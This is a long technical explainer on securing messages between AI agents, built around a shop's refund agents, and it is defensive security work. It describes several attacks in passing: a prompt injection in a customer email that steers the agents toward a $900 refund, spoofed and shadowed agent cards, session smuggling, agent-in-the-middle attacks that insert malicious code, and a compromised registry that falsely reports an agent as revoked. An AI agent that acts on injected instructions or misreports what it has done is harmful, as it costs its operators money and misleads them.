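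In a star, one detection mistake can disrupt every agent. *BlindGuard* (2025), a related defence, missed some compromised outer agents, and their content then reached the whole system through the centre. In another case it wrongly flagged an honest central agent, and cutting that agent's links stopped it from passing anything on. In the shop, this would halt every refund, and an attacker might provoke it deliberately. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better balance from a method that reshapes the links as the agents run, with 58 percent less toxic output on GPT-4o and a success rate above 90 percent. Toxic output is very different from a plausible refund order, though, so I would add automatic cutting to a fixed list rather than replace the list with it.

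### Discovering new agents

A fixed list requires someone to know the agents in advance, whereas A2A supports discovering new ones as needed. *Secure multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, describes how one agent finds another and reads its agent card to learn what it can do and how to authenticate. Suppose the shop's Coordinator needs to confirm that a customer has posted the goods back. With open discovery, it could find a courier company's agent and ask it immediately, but with a fixed list, its request would be refused until a person added that agent.

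The conflict is real, because discovery saves work by leaving that person out. But the new agent describes itself in the card, and the attacker in Sotiropoulos's example only had to copy one. If the Coordinator's model reads the card to decide whether the agent is suitable, the card is also an influence path, even before the two agents exchange any tasks.

Adding even one agent is also a significant change. With no list, a sixth agent raises the number of directed paths from 20 to 30. With the Coordinator's list, the courier needs only one entry and adds two influence paths, but its replies can reach the Payments agent in two hops, just as the Reader's can. *SoK* treats membership as part of the system's security state, so the shop should control who joins as carefully as who holds a key.

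A sensible compromise is to let agents search for new contacts but require approval before adding them to the allow-list. The Coordinator can search for courier agents, then ask an administrator for permission to contact one. The administrator might approve only one question, "has the parcel arrived?", with three possible answers and a 30-day expiry. Approval slows the first contact but not later ones. Owners can also write rules instead of naming individual agents. In the research system SAGA, for example, each agent's owner sets a policy for who may contact it. Rules scale better, but a rule such as "any agent that our courier company has approved" gives the courier company control over part of the shop's list.

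### Stale and over-wide lists

Allow-lists tend to grow because a missing entry causes a visible failure, while an unnecessary one goes unnoticed until an attack. For example, an engineer investigating a fault might let the Reader query the Records agent directly and forget to remove the entry. Someone tired of refused messages might replace four entries with one that lets any customer-service agent contact any other, which would give the shop 20 paths again.

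An allow-list entry can also become too permissive even if nobody edits it. If the shop gives the Mailer a tool for issuing store credit, an injected instruction passed on by the Coordinator can now make the Mailer issue credit. Changes to tools should therefore trigger a review of the list, as changes to agents do.

AWS recommends the equivalent of microsegmentation for agents, with zones based on role, capability and risk, and messages between zones only along documented paths. One common mistake it lists is monitoring each agent's health while ignoring new communication paths between agents. Its most advanced level of practice includes continuous checks for unauthorised connections between zones. These checks can't detect when the allow-list itself no longer matches what the shop needs, so its entries still need owners and expiry dates. Somebody also has to accept that refunds will occasionally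 stop because an entry was renewed late.

Agents that are already running can keep using old rules after an administrator updates them. When an OpenClaw agent starts a child agent, the child copies the rules on which tools the original sender may use. Some runs keep that copy even if an administrator later changes the rules. OpenClaw still applies its current general restrictions, and it looks up the sender's rules again when a new message arrives from outside. But if an administrator withdraws a permission during an attack, work already under way may continue to use it.

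## Enforcing the allow-list

An allow-list has no effect until a program refuses the messages it doesn't permit. Writing the list into the agents' prompts would be the quickest way to apply it, but would leave it open to attack, because a model reads its instructions in the same stream of text as its incoming messages. If the prompt told the Payments agent to take orders only from the Coordinator, an attacker whose text reached that prompt could claim to be the Coordinator or say that the rule had changed.

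AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises the company's reply to NIST's January 2026 request for advice, rejects this approach. Developers can tell a model to respect access limits, but the model can't reliably enforce them. AWS wants predictable code outside the agent to decide which tools, operations and data the agent can reach. It also wants everything that passes between the agent and the outside world to go through that code, with no way round it, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. AWS sells products that do this, but David C at the National Cyber Security Centre, who has no such product to sell, reached much the same conclusion. AWS also expects that specialised agents may eventually replace some of the fixed checks, which would again leave those decisions to a language model.

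The check should also run outside the sending agent's program. If an attacker takes over a Reader that can run code, they may be able to switch off any check inside its program. The Reader cannot change a check that runs where the Payments agent receives messages.

### Network rules between containers

Companies often run each agent in its own container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, lets them all contact one another by default, so all 20 of the shop's directed paths would be open. Microsoft therefore starts with a rule that blocks all traffic between agents except the lookups they need to find one another's addresses. Another rule lets the orchestrator contact the specialist agents on a single numbered port. In the shop, these rules would open only the Coordinator's four paths.

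Microsoft's sample rules are worth testing before use. One rule blocks both incoming and outgoing traffic, and the other allows traffic again only at the specialists' end. Kubernetes requires both ends of a connection to allow it, so the orchestrator couldn't send anything until someone added a rule for its outgoing messages. This failure is safe because work stops and somebody notices, whereas a rule that allows too much traffic produces no error.

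Network rules control only who may open a connection, so they don't stop the Reader's replies, which come back over the connection the Coordinator opened. The sample rules also identify agents by labels attached when the containers start, so a person or program that can change the labels can change who gets through. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* warns against relying on network rules alone because they don't verify the caller's identity.

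Microsoft adds monitoring in case the rules fail. Its sample query compares the network's logs with a list of normal paths and raises an alert when agents use any other path more than five times. The threshold cuts down on false alarms, but an attacker who found a gap would need only one message to order a payment. The query also can't detect the $900 order, because it travels along a normal path.

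### Mutual TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. When a browser connects to a bank, the server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file that links a name to a cryptographic key. The customer usually has no certificate and logs in another way. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates, so each program can confirm which program it is connected to.

Developers can add this without rewriting their agents by using a service mesh, a set of small programs called proxies that handle the agents' network traffic. When the Coordinator sends an order, its proxy intercepts it and connects to the Payments agent's proxy. The two proxies check each other's certificates, and the Coordinator's proxy then encrypts the order and sends it. The receiving proxy decrypts the order and passes it to the Payments agent. Neither agent handles any of the cryptography, and the mesh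 renews the certificates automatically.

Microsoft says an attacker who takes over one agent can't call another without the agent's certificate. That would stop a hijacked Reader from posing as the Coordinator, but the Reader could still pass on planted instructions under its own certificate.

Mutual TLS also doesn't create an allow-list. In Istio, a widely used service mesh, an agent with no access policy accepts connections from everyone, according to Istio's *Use Layer 4 security policy*. It also accepts unencrypted traffic from outside the mesh unless an administrator chooses the strict setting. A shop could therefore turn on Istio, encrypt its agents' traffic, and still have all 20 paths open. Once an administrator attaches a policy to an agent, Istio refuses every connection the policy doesn't allow.

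### The Kagenti trial

In Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026), Roy Belio describes running agents for two weeks in January 2026 on Kagenti, an experimental Red Hat system built on Kubernetes and Istio. He set up a coordinator, a worker and a critic. Kagenti automatically gave each agent a certificate that named its group and role, and kept renewing it, so there were no long-lived passwords to steal. A proxy on each machine served all the agents there, so each agent didn't need its own.

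Belio's rules let agents in one group contact one another and let Kagenti's own control software contact them. He tested the rules with requests from the agents' group, the control software and an unauthorised group. The proxy reset the unauthorised connection before any web request could pass over it, so the caller's text, including any prompt injection, never reached a model.

The rules would be too broad for the refund example, though. If the shop put all five agents in one group, as Belio did with his three, the Reader could contact the Payments agent directly. Istio can also restrict access to a single named identity, so the shop could give each of the four outer agents a policy that admits only the Coordinator. Belio's test confirms that the proxy blocks outsiders, but he didn't test whether it could separate agents that work together.

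Belio also tried to limit the agents to GET requests, which normally fetch something, and POST requests, which submit something. He found that the machine's shared proxy ignored this rule, because it works only on connections (layer 4 in networking terms) and not on the content of requests (layer 7). To enforce the rule, he would have needed a waypoint proxy, an extra proxy that reads each request on its way to the agent. He considered the connection rules sufficient for his trial.

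According to Istio, however, the layer 4 proxy fails safe on such a rule by refusing the connection. *A Guide to Authorization Policy in Ambient Mesh*, from the networking company Solo.io, explains that the proxy removes any allow rule whose conditions it can't check, then blocks traffic that no remaining allow rule covers. These accounts may well be compatible, because Belio had another rule that let agents in the group contact one another. If the proxy removed only the rule about methods, that wider rule would still have let everything through.

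Whatever the cause, a person reading Belio's settings would have seen a restriction, even though it had no effect. The shop can find such an error only by sending a message that the rules should block. It should also check that the refusal appears in the logs, because Belio twice lost his agents' activity records without warning. The agents first sent them to the wrong port, and later a filter discarded them because they lacked the expected tags.

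Waypoint proxies can also break existing rules. When the Coordinator's order passes through a waypoint, the proxy at the Payments agent's end sees the waypoint's identity instead of the Coordinator's, so a rule that admits only the Coordinator would refuse legitimate orders. Istio advises moving that rule to the waypoint and adding another at the Payments agent that accepts traffic only from the waypoint. Without the added rule, an agent could bypass the content checks by contacting the Payments agent directly, which would violate complete mediation.

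### Gateways that read the request

Restricting HTTP methods would do little to stop the refund anyway. In the A2A format that Belio's agents used, a request to summarise an email and an order to send money can both be sent as POST requests. The difference is in the message body, so the shop needs a gateway that can read A2A.

Google Cloud describes a way to enforce the allow-list with Envoy, a widely used proxy. An extension parses each message and passes details such as the tool name in an MCP call, or the attributes of an A2A message, to Envoy's existing access controls, so the controls don't each have to parse the agents' formats. Istio's *Use agentgateway* describes another option, a proxy designed for agent traffic that can serve as a waypoint.

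With such a gateway, the shop can enforce the fixed task labels on its allow-list. The Coordinator may send "summarise email" to the Reader and "pay refund" to the Payments agent, and the gateway refuses any other combination. AWS says its product can also inspect the individual parameters of a tool call, so the shop could refuse any refund above the manager's $200 limit. To refuse a false claim for $190 as well, the gateway would need data showing that the shop owes $120 on order 81 and which card the customer used.

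Free text remains a problem because the gateway can't determine from a summary's wording whether the customer asked for $900 openly or planted the figure. The gateway also has to inspect messages unencrypted, so an attacker who took it over could read and possibly change everything that passes through it.

### SAGA: permission that runs out

With network rules and certificates alone, an agent on the allow-list can send unlimited messages until someone removes its entry. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which permission to contact an agent expires after a set time or number of requests. The system is meant for agents on different people's devices, such as two calendar agents arranging a meeting, but a single company could use it too. A central registry, called the Provider, stores the agents' identities, public keys and contact rules, but the agents' messages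 to each other don't pass through it.

If the shop used SAGA for the Coordinator's orders to the Payments agent, it would work like this:

1. The shop's administrator registers as a user. An outside identity service confirms that the administrator is a real person, so that agents can't register other agents by themselves.
2. The administrator registers both agents, creating for each one a certificate for mutual TLS, a long-term access key and a batch of one-time keys. Each key has a public half, which goes to the registry, and a secret half, which stays with the agent. The administrator signs the public halves, so other agents can detect a substitute.
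3. The administrator writes a contact policy for the Payments agent, stating which agents may contact it and how many one-time keys each may use.
4. The Coordinator asks the registry for the Payments agent. The registry checks the policy, hands over the Payments agent's address and one of its one-time public keys, and takes one off the Coordinator's allowance.
5. The agents connect using mutual TLS and check each other's signatures. Each then combines one of its own secret keys with one of the other agent's public keys, which gives both of them the same shared key.
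6. The Payments agent creates an access token containing an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. It encrypts the token with the shared key and sends it to the Coordinator, which attaches it to every order.

Each rule in a contact policy can name a single agent or use a pattern, such as any email agent at a certain company. If several rules match, the most specific one applies, even if it grants fewer keys. In one of Syros and colleagues' examples, a broad rule gives every agent at a company 25 keys, but a calendar agent named individually gets only 15. If no rule matches, the registry refuses the request.

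The shared key comes from the Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method that lets two parties agree on a secret without sending it. Both start with the same public numbers, say 23 and 5. Suppose the Coordinator's secret number is 3. It raises 5 to the power of 3, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder, 10. If the Payments agent's one-time secret is 4, the same calculation gives a remainder of 4. These remainders are the public halves. The Coordinator raises the Payments agent's public half, 4, to the power of 3, and the Payments agent raises the Coordinator's public half, 10, to the power of 4. Both divide their results by 23 and get the same remainder, 18, which is their shared secret.

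In general, if the public numbers are p and g and the secrets are x and y, both parties arrive at the remainder when g^(xy) is divided by p. An eavesdropper could break the example by trying every possible secret. SAGA uses a version based on elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which nobody knows a practical way to break. The registry can't work out the shared key either, because it holds only the public halves.

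The token also contains the Coordinator's public key. If another agent steals the token and presents it, the Payments agent finds that the key doesn't match the sender's and closes the connection. The Payments agent accepts a request only if the token belongs to the sender, hasn't expired and still has requests left. When the token runs out, the Coordinator must get another from the registry.

#### What SAGA costs

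Most of the cryptography takes a few milliseconds. Registering a user or an agent takes the registry about 200 milliseconds, but only once. Checking a token takes about a quarter of a millisecond at each end. The larger cost is the trip to the registry for each new token, so the total for m requests is roughly:

(round trip to the registry + 7 milliseconds) × (m ÷ requests per token, rounded up)

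An agent making 100 requests has to go through setup ten times if each token allows 10 requests, and twice if each allows 50. The higher limit also lets a hijacked agent make more requests before it has to return to the registry.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with pairs of agents that scheduled a meeting, compiled an expense report and wrote a blog post. They assumed that one agent was in Asia, the other was in Europe and the registry was in the western United States, and that each token covered ten requests. Under these assumptions, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task. The language models took 27 seconds on the expense report, 50 on the meeting and 364 on the blog post, so the overhead was below 0.6 percent in every case. The agents completed all three tasks, as expected, since SAGA doesn't change the content of their messages.

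#### What a permitted agent can still do

Syros and colleagues also programmed eight attacks. SAGA stopped seven of them, in which a malicious agent:

- connected without a valid certificate
- connected without a one-time key or token
- used an expired or exhausted token
- presented another agent's registration as its own
- used a token issued to another agent
- contacted an agent whose policy excluded it
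- tried to register copies of itself.

In the remaining attack, the malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA accepted its requests until the token ran out. Syros and colleagues call this a short-lived window of vulnerability. A legitimate agent that an attacker has taken over can likewise use any tokens it already holds, and it can approach every agent whose contact policy admits it.

The window can last longer than one token because, when a token expires, the hijacked agent can ask the registry for another one-time key. The registry will supply it if the agent has some of its allowance left and nobody has noticed the problem. If the shop gives the Coordinator 15 keys and each token allows 10 requests, an attacker could send up to 150 requests before the administrator had to issue more keys, and the $900 payment takes only one request.

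An owner who notices the abuse can block the agent by changing the contact policy. Syros and colleagues say this also makes the agent's current token useless. But the registry applies the policy when it hands out keys, and the checks the paper lists for each request cover only the token's holder, expiry and remaining requests. A shop that used SAGA should therefore make sure that blocking an agent also cancels its tokens.

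SAGA's contact policies also protect only the agent that receives a request, not the one that sends it. When the Coordinator asks the Reader for a summary, the policy protects the Reader, but the planted instruction reaches the Coordinator in the reply. Unit 42's session smuggling attack would get through in the same way.

Syros and colleagues argue that limiting the number of interactions protects against malicious text that spreads from agent to agent. Such a limit should slow an attack that needs many messages, such as a self-copying prompt. But their experiments didn't include prompt injection, and they recommend using SAGA alongside defences against it.

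### When the registry is malicious

SAGA relies on its registry to follow the rules. Syros and colleagues allow that the registry might be used to monitor who contacts whom, but assume that it won't give false information. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), the last two of whom also worked on SAGA, drop that assumption in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. The registry would probably run on rented cloud machines, where a dishonest employee or an intruder could take over part of it.

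Laws and colleagues divided the possible attacks into six categories and carried out 16 attacks on a working copy of SAGA.

| What the registry does | Example | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps legitimate users out | Changes a new user's password before storing it | 2 |
| Hides who is responsible for an agent | Skips the identity check on a new user | 1 |
| Leaks private data | Copies users' email addresses and passwords | 2 |
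| Stops owners from managing their agents | Discards an order to revoke an agent, then reports success | 2 |
| Allows forbidden contact | Hands over all of an agent's one-time keys at once | 4 |
| Blocks permitted contact | Deletes an agent's one-time keys | 5 |

The false report of success may be the most dangerous for the shop. Suppose the administrator removes a hijacked Coordinator from the Payments agent's contact policy. The registry confirms the change but never makes it, so the Coordinator keeps collecting keys while the administrator believes the problem is over. Laws and colleagues also warn about attackers who combine categories. If the registry skips the identity check and also allows forbidden contact, an agent that nobody can trace to a person can contact agents that should be off limits to it.

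#### Replicating the registry

The strongest remedy is to run several copies of the registry and require them to agree on every change. Many systems already keep copies in case a machine crashes, and three are enough to survive one crash. A copy that sends false information is harder to handle because it can send different versions to different copies. This is called a Byzantine fault, and surviving one takes four copies. In general, a system needs 2f + 1 copies to withstand f crashes and 3f + 1 to withstand f Byzantine faults. Handling Byzantine faults also requires the copies to exchange far more messages, roughly in proportion to the square of their number.

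In tests by Laws and colleagues, the registry with Byzantine replication handled only about 1 percent as many contact requests as ordinary SAGA did, and contact requests are the most common kind. The tests replicated only the database. The full design also replicates the part of the registry that makes access decisions, so it would presumably be slower still.

Even so, Byzantine replication might be practical for a small deployment. In a test of complete tasks, it raised the delay that SAGA added from about 0.3 seconds to 2.5, while the language models took between 8 and 34 seconds. The loss of capacity matters much more to a registry that serves thousands of agents than to one that serves five. Replication doesn't prevent leaks, because a malicious copy can still pass on whatever data it holds.

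#### Monitoring and auditing

The less demanding remedies try to detect a malicious registry instead of preventing it from acting. With monitoring, the company that runs the machines keeps a separate record of requests that reach the registry and compares it with changes in the database. If an administrator asks to revoke an agent and no matching change appears within a short time, the monitor reports the request as suppressed. It can also detect changes nobody requested and decisions that contradict the contact policy.

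Monitoring kept about 95 percent of SAGA's capacity and detected every attack in the test after a brief delay. Laws and colleagues set the monitor to wait a tenth of a second for matching entries, which avoided nearly all false alarms between the east and west coasts of the United States. The method depends on records that the registry can't alter. It also detects attacks only after they happen, so the Payments agent may already have acted on a forbidden order.

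Users can audit the registry without access to its machines. An auditor sends requests whose correct outcome it already knows. For example, it may register two agents whose policies forbid contact and check whether the registry lets them connect. It can also try to register a user with invalid credentials, contact an agent it has just revoked, or connect two agents that have permission. SAGA kept about 85 percent of its capacity when audits made up a quarter of its traffic.

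The chance that one round of auditing catches the registry cheating is 1 − (1 − αq)^m, where m is the number of checks in a round, α is the chance that the registry cheats on any given request, and q is the chance that a check detects cheating when it occurs. With four checks that never miss, a registry that cheats on 30 percent of requests has a 76 percent chance of being caught in each round. At one round every 15 seconds, detection takes about 20 seconds on average. If the registry cheats on one request in a thousand, detection takes about an hour on average.

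This calculation assumes that the registry gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. Laws and colleagues advise auditors to blend in by imitating ordinary users' software, timing and habits. But if the registry gave wrong answers only when one particular agent looked up the Payments agent, the auditor's test agents would never see one, however well they blended in. The experiment didn't cover this case, because its attacks affected all users and agents alike. Monitoring should be better at catching such a registry, since it checks the real requests.

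Laws and colleagues also propose dividing the registry into parts with different levels of protection. The shop could keep the Payments agent's record in a part with Byzantine replication and the other agents' records in parts with monitoring. When one part in ten was replicated, the average delay was about twice that of ordinary SAGA. Requests for the Payments agent would still face the full delay of replication, which seems acceptable for a refund.

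### What AWS and Microsoft ask for

Besides network rules, mutual TLS and alerts, Microsoft recommends that agents and the services they use have no public addresses and that all outside requests enter through one gateway. AWS suggests three tiers of trust zone: public, internal and privileged. In the shop, the Reader would be in the public zone and the Payments agent in the privileged one. AWS also recommends giving each agent its own list of permitted callers and checking the caller's identity again at the tool. If the Reader bypassed the Payments agent and reached the payment tool, that second check would refuse the call.

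In *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, AWS generally considers an encrypted, authenticated connection sufficient for direct messages within a zone, and adds signatures for messages that cross zones or wait in a queue. AWS also suggests accepting A2A connections only from coordinators whose agent cards show the expected identity and trust level. This is safe only if the caller also proves its identity, because an attacker can copy a card.

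Unlike these recommendations, SAGA makes each permission to contact an agent expire. The cloud guidance is stronger on tools, which SAGA leaves to other defences. Both rely on whoever controls the rules being trustworthy. In a shop that uses Kubernetes, an attacker with control of the administrator's account could open a path from the Reader to the Payments agent as easily as a malicious registry could.

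The continuous checks that AWS recommends could catch such a change. But its ready-made checks cover only basic mistakes, such as ports left open to the internet, so the shop would have to write checks for its own zones. It could also apply the auditing idea with little effort by running a harmless test agent that tries to contact the Payments agent every few minutes and calls the administrator if it gets through. Red Hat's trial included the same kind of test, run once by hand.

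## Signing messages between agents

Mutual TLS protects the Coordinator's payment order only while it travels over one connection. If the shop uses a gateway that reads each order, the Coordinator's connection ends there, and the Payments agent can confirm only that the order came through the gateway, not that the Coordinator wrote it. The internet standard *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), by Backman, Richer and Sporny, gives this gap as a reason to sign the message itself.

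Queues leave a similar gap. AWS points out that once a message is waiting in a queue, no connection protects it, and the receiver can't detect a change made there. Someone with access to the queue could change $120 to $900 before the Payments agent collected the order. A signature travels with the message, so the Payments agent can check for changes no matter how many gateways and queues the order has passed through.

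### Preparing and signing the order

Before the $120 order leaves, the Coordinator's program adds the sender, the receiver, the session, the time and a one-use number, which is a random number long enough that no two messages should ever share it. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes a protocol from the company Cygnux Labs that signs very similar fields. A simplified order might look like this, with the amount in cents and the one-use number shortened:

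```
{"type": "agent message", "from": "coordinator", "to": "payments",
 "session": "s-204", "time": "2026-10-07T09:30:00Z",
 "number": "8f3c61d0", "task": "pay refund",
 "args": {"order": 81, "amount": 12000}}
```

A signature covers exact bytes, but JSON, the text format used here, allows many ways of writing the same order. The documentation for *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software library for A2A, notes that common Rust and Python tools put the fields in different orders. A signature made with one could therefore fail under the other, although nobody had altered anything. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, solve this with one fixed form. It sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and writes each number in a standard way:

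```
{"args":{"amount":12000,"order":81},"from":"coordinator","number":"8f3c61d0","session":"s-204","task":"pay refund","time":"2026-10-07T09:30:00Z","to":"payments","type":"agent message"}
```

The Coordinator's side signs these bytes and attaches the signature. The order can be sent in any layout because the Payments agent's side converts it back to the fixed form before checking the signature.

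The sender and receiver also have to read the JSON the same way. If an order contained two "amount" fields, one program might use the first and another the last, so Ghosh rejects any message with a repeated field name. He also found that two checking programs gave different results on 5 of 879 test messages, all because of numbers such as 1e400 (a 1 followed by 400 zeros). One program read these numbers as infinity and the other rejected them, but both now reject them.

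### Checking the order

In outline, the whole procedure is:

```
to send an order:
    add the sender, receiver, session, time and a new one-use number
    bytes = the order in its fixed form
    signature = sign(sender's secret key, bytes)
    send the order with its signature

on receiving an order:
    key = the public key on file for the named sender
    refuse if there is no such key
    refuse if the signature doesn't fit the order's fixed form and the key
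    refuse if the order names a different receiver
    refuse if the session isn't open
    refuse if the time is more than 5 minutes from now
    refuse if the time is earlier than the start of the number record
    refuse if the record already holds this number for this sender
    add the sender, number and time to the record
    pass the order to the agent
```

The program checks the signature first so that an outsider can't fill the record with numbers from forged orders. It also has to look up the number and record it in one indivisible step, or two copies of the same order that arrive at the same moment could both pass.

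Each field prevents a different attack, and it does so only if the signature covers it.

| Field left unsigned | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Order number and amount | Anyone who handles the message can change $120 to $900. |
| Sender | If several agents sign with one key, an attacker can relabel the Reader's message as the Coordinator's. |
| Receiver | If the shop has two Payments agents, each with its own record, an attacker can deliver the same order to both. |
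| Session | An attacker can move an order into another manager's session and use up that session's limits. |
| Time | An old order works again once the receiver has deleted its number. |
| One-use number | A copied order pays out again each time it arrives within the five minutes. |
| Type | A signature on another kind of document may pass as a signature on an order. |

The time check lets the Payments agent delete a one-use number after five minutes, because the order would by then be too old to accept. Otherwise, the agent would have to keep every number forever. The shop needs reasonably accurate clocks for this, and an order that waits in a queue for ten minutes will need a new signature.

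A restart can erase the receiver's record of message numbers. Ghosh therefore has a restarted receiver refuse every message signed before its new record began, and honest senders send theirs again. He also limits the record to 4,096 numbers per sender by default. When it is full, the receiver deletes the number that arrived earliest and notes that message's timestamp. It then refuses anything from the same sender with that timestamp or an earlier one. Because the receiver keeps a separate record for each sender, a hijacked Reader can't push out the Coordinator's numbers by sending thousands of messages.

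In Ghosh's tests, a modelled receiver that used RFC 9421 signatures, a five-minute window and a list of used numbers in memory caught 30 of 50 replayed messages. It missed the 10 that arrived after a restart and the 10 that only the per-sender cut-off time would have caught. Ghosh's own protocol rejected all 50. If the shop runs several copies of the Payments agent, those copies also need to share one record, or an attacker could send the same order to each of them.

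Duplicates also occur without an attacker. For example, A2A's push notifications may arrive more than once, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The number record catches exact copies, but it doesn't catch a repeated refund order that the Coordinator has signed afresh. To prevent a second refund, the payment tool has to check whether the shop has already refunded order 81.

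### Signing the HTTP request or the message

A2A messages usually travel as HTTP requests, the format that web browsers use. RFC 9421 lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign, such as the destination address and particular headers (the labelled lines that precede the body). Backman and colleagues designed the signature to remain valid when gateways make permitted, harmless changes to a request, such as reordering the headers.

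To sign a message body under RFC 9421, the sender computes a hash of the body (a short value that changes if the text changes), puts the hash in a header and signs the header. If the shop forgot to require that the signature cover that header, a gateway could change the amount in the body and the signature would still be valid. Backman and colleagues leave such choices to each application, which must specify the parts to sign, how to find the keys and which algorithms to accept. So if a supplier says only that its agents use RFC 9421, the shop still doesn't know whether the signature covers the payment.

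The alternative is to put the signature inside the message, as Ghosh does. This suits orders that wait in a queue or move between protocols, because the original HTTP request may no longer exist when the Payments agent checks the signature. Ghosh's signed message can travel as one part of an A2A message, but the signature doesn't cover the other parts, so the Payments agent's program should keep them out of the model's prompt. Otherwise, an attacker could leave the signed order intact and add a sentence beside it.

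### Signed agent cards

A2A 1.0 defines optional signatures for agent cards, but not for messages. The required card fields listed in specification.website's *A2A agent cards* include the agent's name, skills and addresses, but not a signature. Under the specification, cards "may" carry signatures and clients "should" verify any they find, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post from the software company API7. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A company can therefore sign all its cards without its partners ever checking the signatures.

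The signing procedure resembles the one for the refund order. Version 0.3 of A2A added a field for card signatures, and version 1.0 defined how to produce and check them. The publisher puts the card into the RFC 8785 form and signs it. The signature identifies the key and can include a web address where clients can fetch that key. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where clients send their work. If the false card kept the original signature, verification would fail.

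An attacker could instead remove the signature, and a client that checks signatures only when they are present would accept the card. The attacker could also sign the false card with a new key and give that key's address, so the signature would be mathematically valid. The shop should therefore refuse unsigned cards and keep its own list of acceptable keys. Ghumare explains that a valid signature protects the card's contents, but the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key.

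A signed card from the courier's agent would help the shop's Coordinator connect to the right address, but the signature would not cover the messages the two agents then exchanged.

### Shared keys and public keys

The shop can protect its messages with shared keys or public-key signatures. With a shared key, the Coordinator's program hashes the order together with a secret that the Payments agent also has, producing a code called an HMAC. The Payments agent repeats the calculation and compares the two codes.

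Public-key signatures use a secret key to sign and a public key to check. Ghosh uses one called Ed25519, and a toy version with small numbers shows the idea. Everyone knows the numbers 23 and 2. The Coordinator's secret key is 3. Its public key is the remainder after dividing 2^3 by 23, which is 8. To sign an order:

1. The Coordinator's side picks a new secret number for this message, say 5, and divides 2^5 by 23, which leaves 9.
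2. It hashes the 9, its public key and the order together. Suppose the hash is 4.
3. It calculates 5 + 4 × 3 = 17, divides by 11 and keeps the remainder, 6. (It uses 11 because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.) The signature is the pair 9 and 6.

The Payments agent's side computes the same hash, 4, from the order it received. It then divides 2^6 by 23, which leaves a remainder of 18, and divides 9 × 8^4 by 23, which also leaves 18, so it accepts the signature. If somebody had changed the amount and the hash had become 5, the second remainder would have been 6 and the check would have failed. In general, if g is the shared base, A the public key, k the hash and (R, S) the signature, the receiver checks that g^S and R × A^k leave the same remainder. Ed25519 does an equivalent check on an elliptic curve, with far larger numbers.

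Either agent could have produced the HMAC on an order. The Payments agent can therefore attribute an order it didn't write to the Coordinator, but an auditor can't tell which of the two wrote it. A public-key signature shows that the order came from the Coordinator's side, as long as only that side can use the secret key. Somebody who breaks into the Payments agent also can't forge the signature, because only the public key is stored there.

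The number of shared keys also grows quickly. If every pair of agents needs its own key, n agents need n(n − 1)/2 keys. The shop's five agents would need 10, though the Coordinator's star-shaped allow-list reduces this to 4. If all five shared one key, a hijacked Reader could forge orders from the Coordinator. AWS warns against a single shared encryption key and recommends separate keys for each trust zone. That limits the damage from a leak, but agents that share their zone's signing key can still impersonate one another. The shop has only five agents, so it can give each its own key.

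Speed shouldn't be the deciding factor in signing messages. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, added HMACs to tool calls, which took under 0.1 milliseconds per call. One of Ghosh's verifiers took about half a millisecond to check a signed message with a signed permission attached. Both times are negligible compared with how long the language models took in tests of SAGA, whose agents also hold their own keys.

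### Agent-in-the-middle attacks and MIRROR

An agent-in-the-middle attack changes messages on their way between two agents without taking over either one. He, Lin and colleagues described it in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025). Lun, Kolte and colleagues recreated the attack in *MIRROR* (2026), working from that description because the original code wasn't public. In their version, the attacker was a language model that intercepted each message, kept its format and added a harmful instruction, such as one to insert a malicious function into a program.

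Lun and colleagues tested the attack on two multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, with four network shapes. On two sets of programming problems, it succeeded in every task with AutoGen, whatever the network shape, and in 16 to 59 percent of tasks with CAMEL. They caution that these rates depend on how they rebuilt the attack.

A signature would expose such a change, because the attacker couldn't sign the new text. MIRROR is for organisations that don't want to issue and manage keys. It sends the same message by several routes, for example through gateways run by different providers, and compares what arrives. With five routes, three carry the full message and its hash, and two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message if at least three of the five hashes agree, and uses the text from a route where it matches those hashes. A route that delivers nothing in time counts as a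 missing vote, so an attacker can't lower the threshold by blocking routes.

The hash isn't secret, so an attacker who changes a message can compute a new one. The protection comes entirely from the attacker not controlling most of the routes. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two of the five routes, but every attack succeeded when the attacker controlled three or more. Lun and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that they built it correctly. In another test, with the MetaGPT framework and Gemini 2.5 Pro, MIRROR reduced the attack's success rate to zero on two sets of programming problems, from 90 percent on one and 100 percent on the other.

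MIRROR used no more model tokens than the undefended system, while asking a language model to judge each message used 35 times as many. In the AutoGen and CAMEL tests, the judge also wrongly blocked up to 44.2 percent of harmless outputs. MIRROR does add network traffic and delay, but Lun and colleagues didn't measure the delay.

The routes also have to be independent. If one provider runs all five, an attacker who breaks into that provider controls every vote. If three providers split the routes two, two and one, the system can survive losing any one provider, unless two of them secretly rent the same machines. All the routes in the experiments shared one underlying service, so the results don't show whether real routes would fail separately.

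Lun and colleagues say signatures are stronger than MIRROR because the receiver can detect a change even when only one route exists, though they didn't test the two against each other. They recommend signatures wherever an organisation already has a system for managing keys. The shop fits this description, since it runs all five of its agents and could give each one a key. MIRROR makes more sense for companies whose agents meet occasionally and have no common way to exchange keys. MIRROR also assumes the sending agent is honest. If the customer's email had steered the Coordinator, MIRROR would deliver five matching votes for the $900 order.

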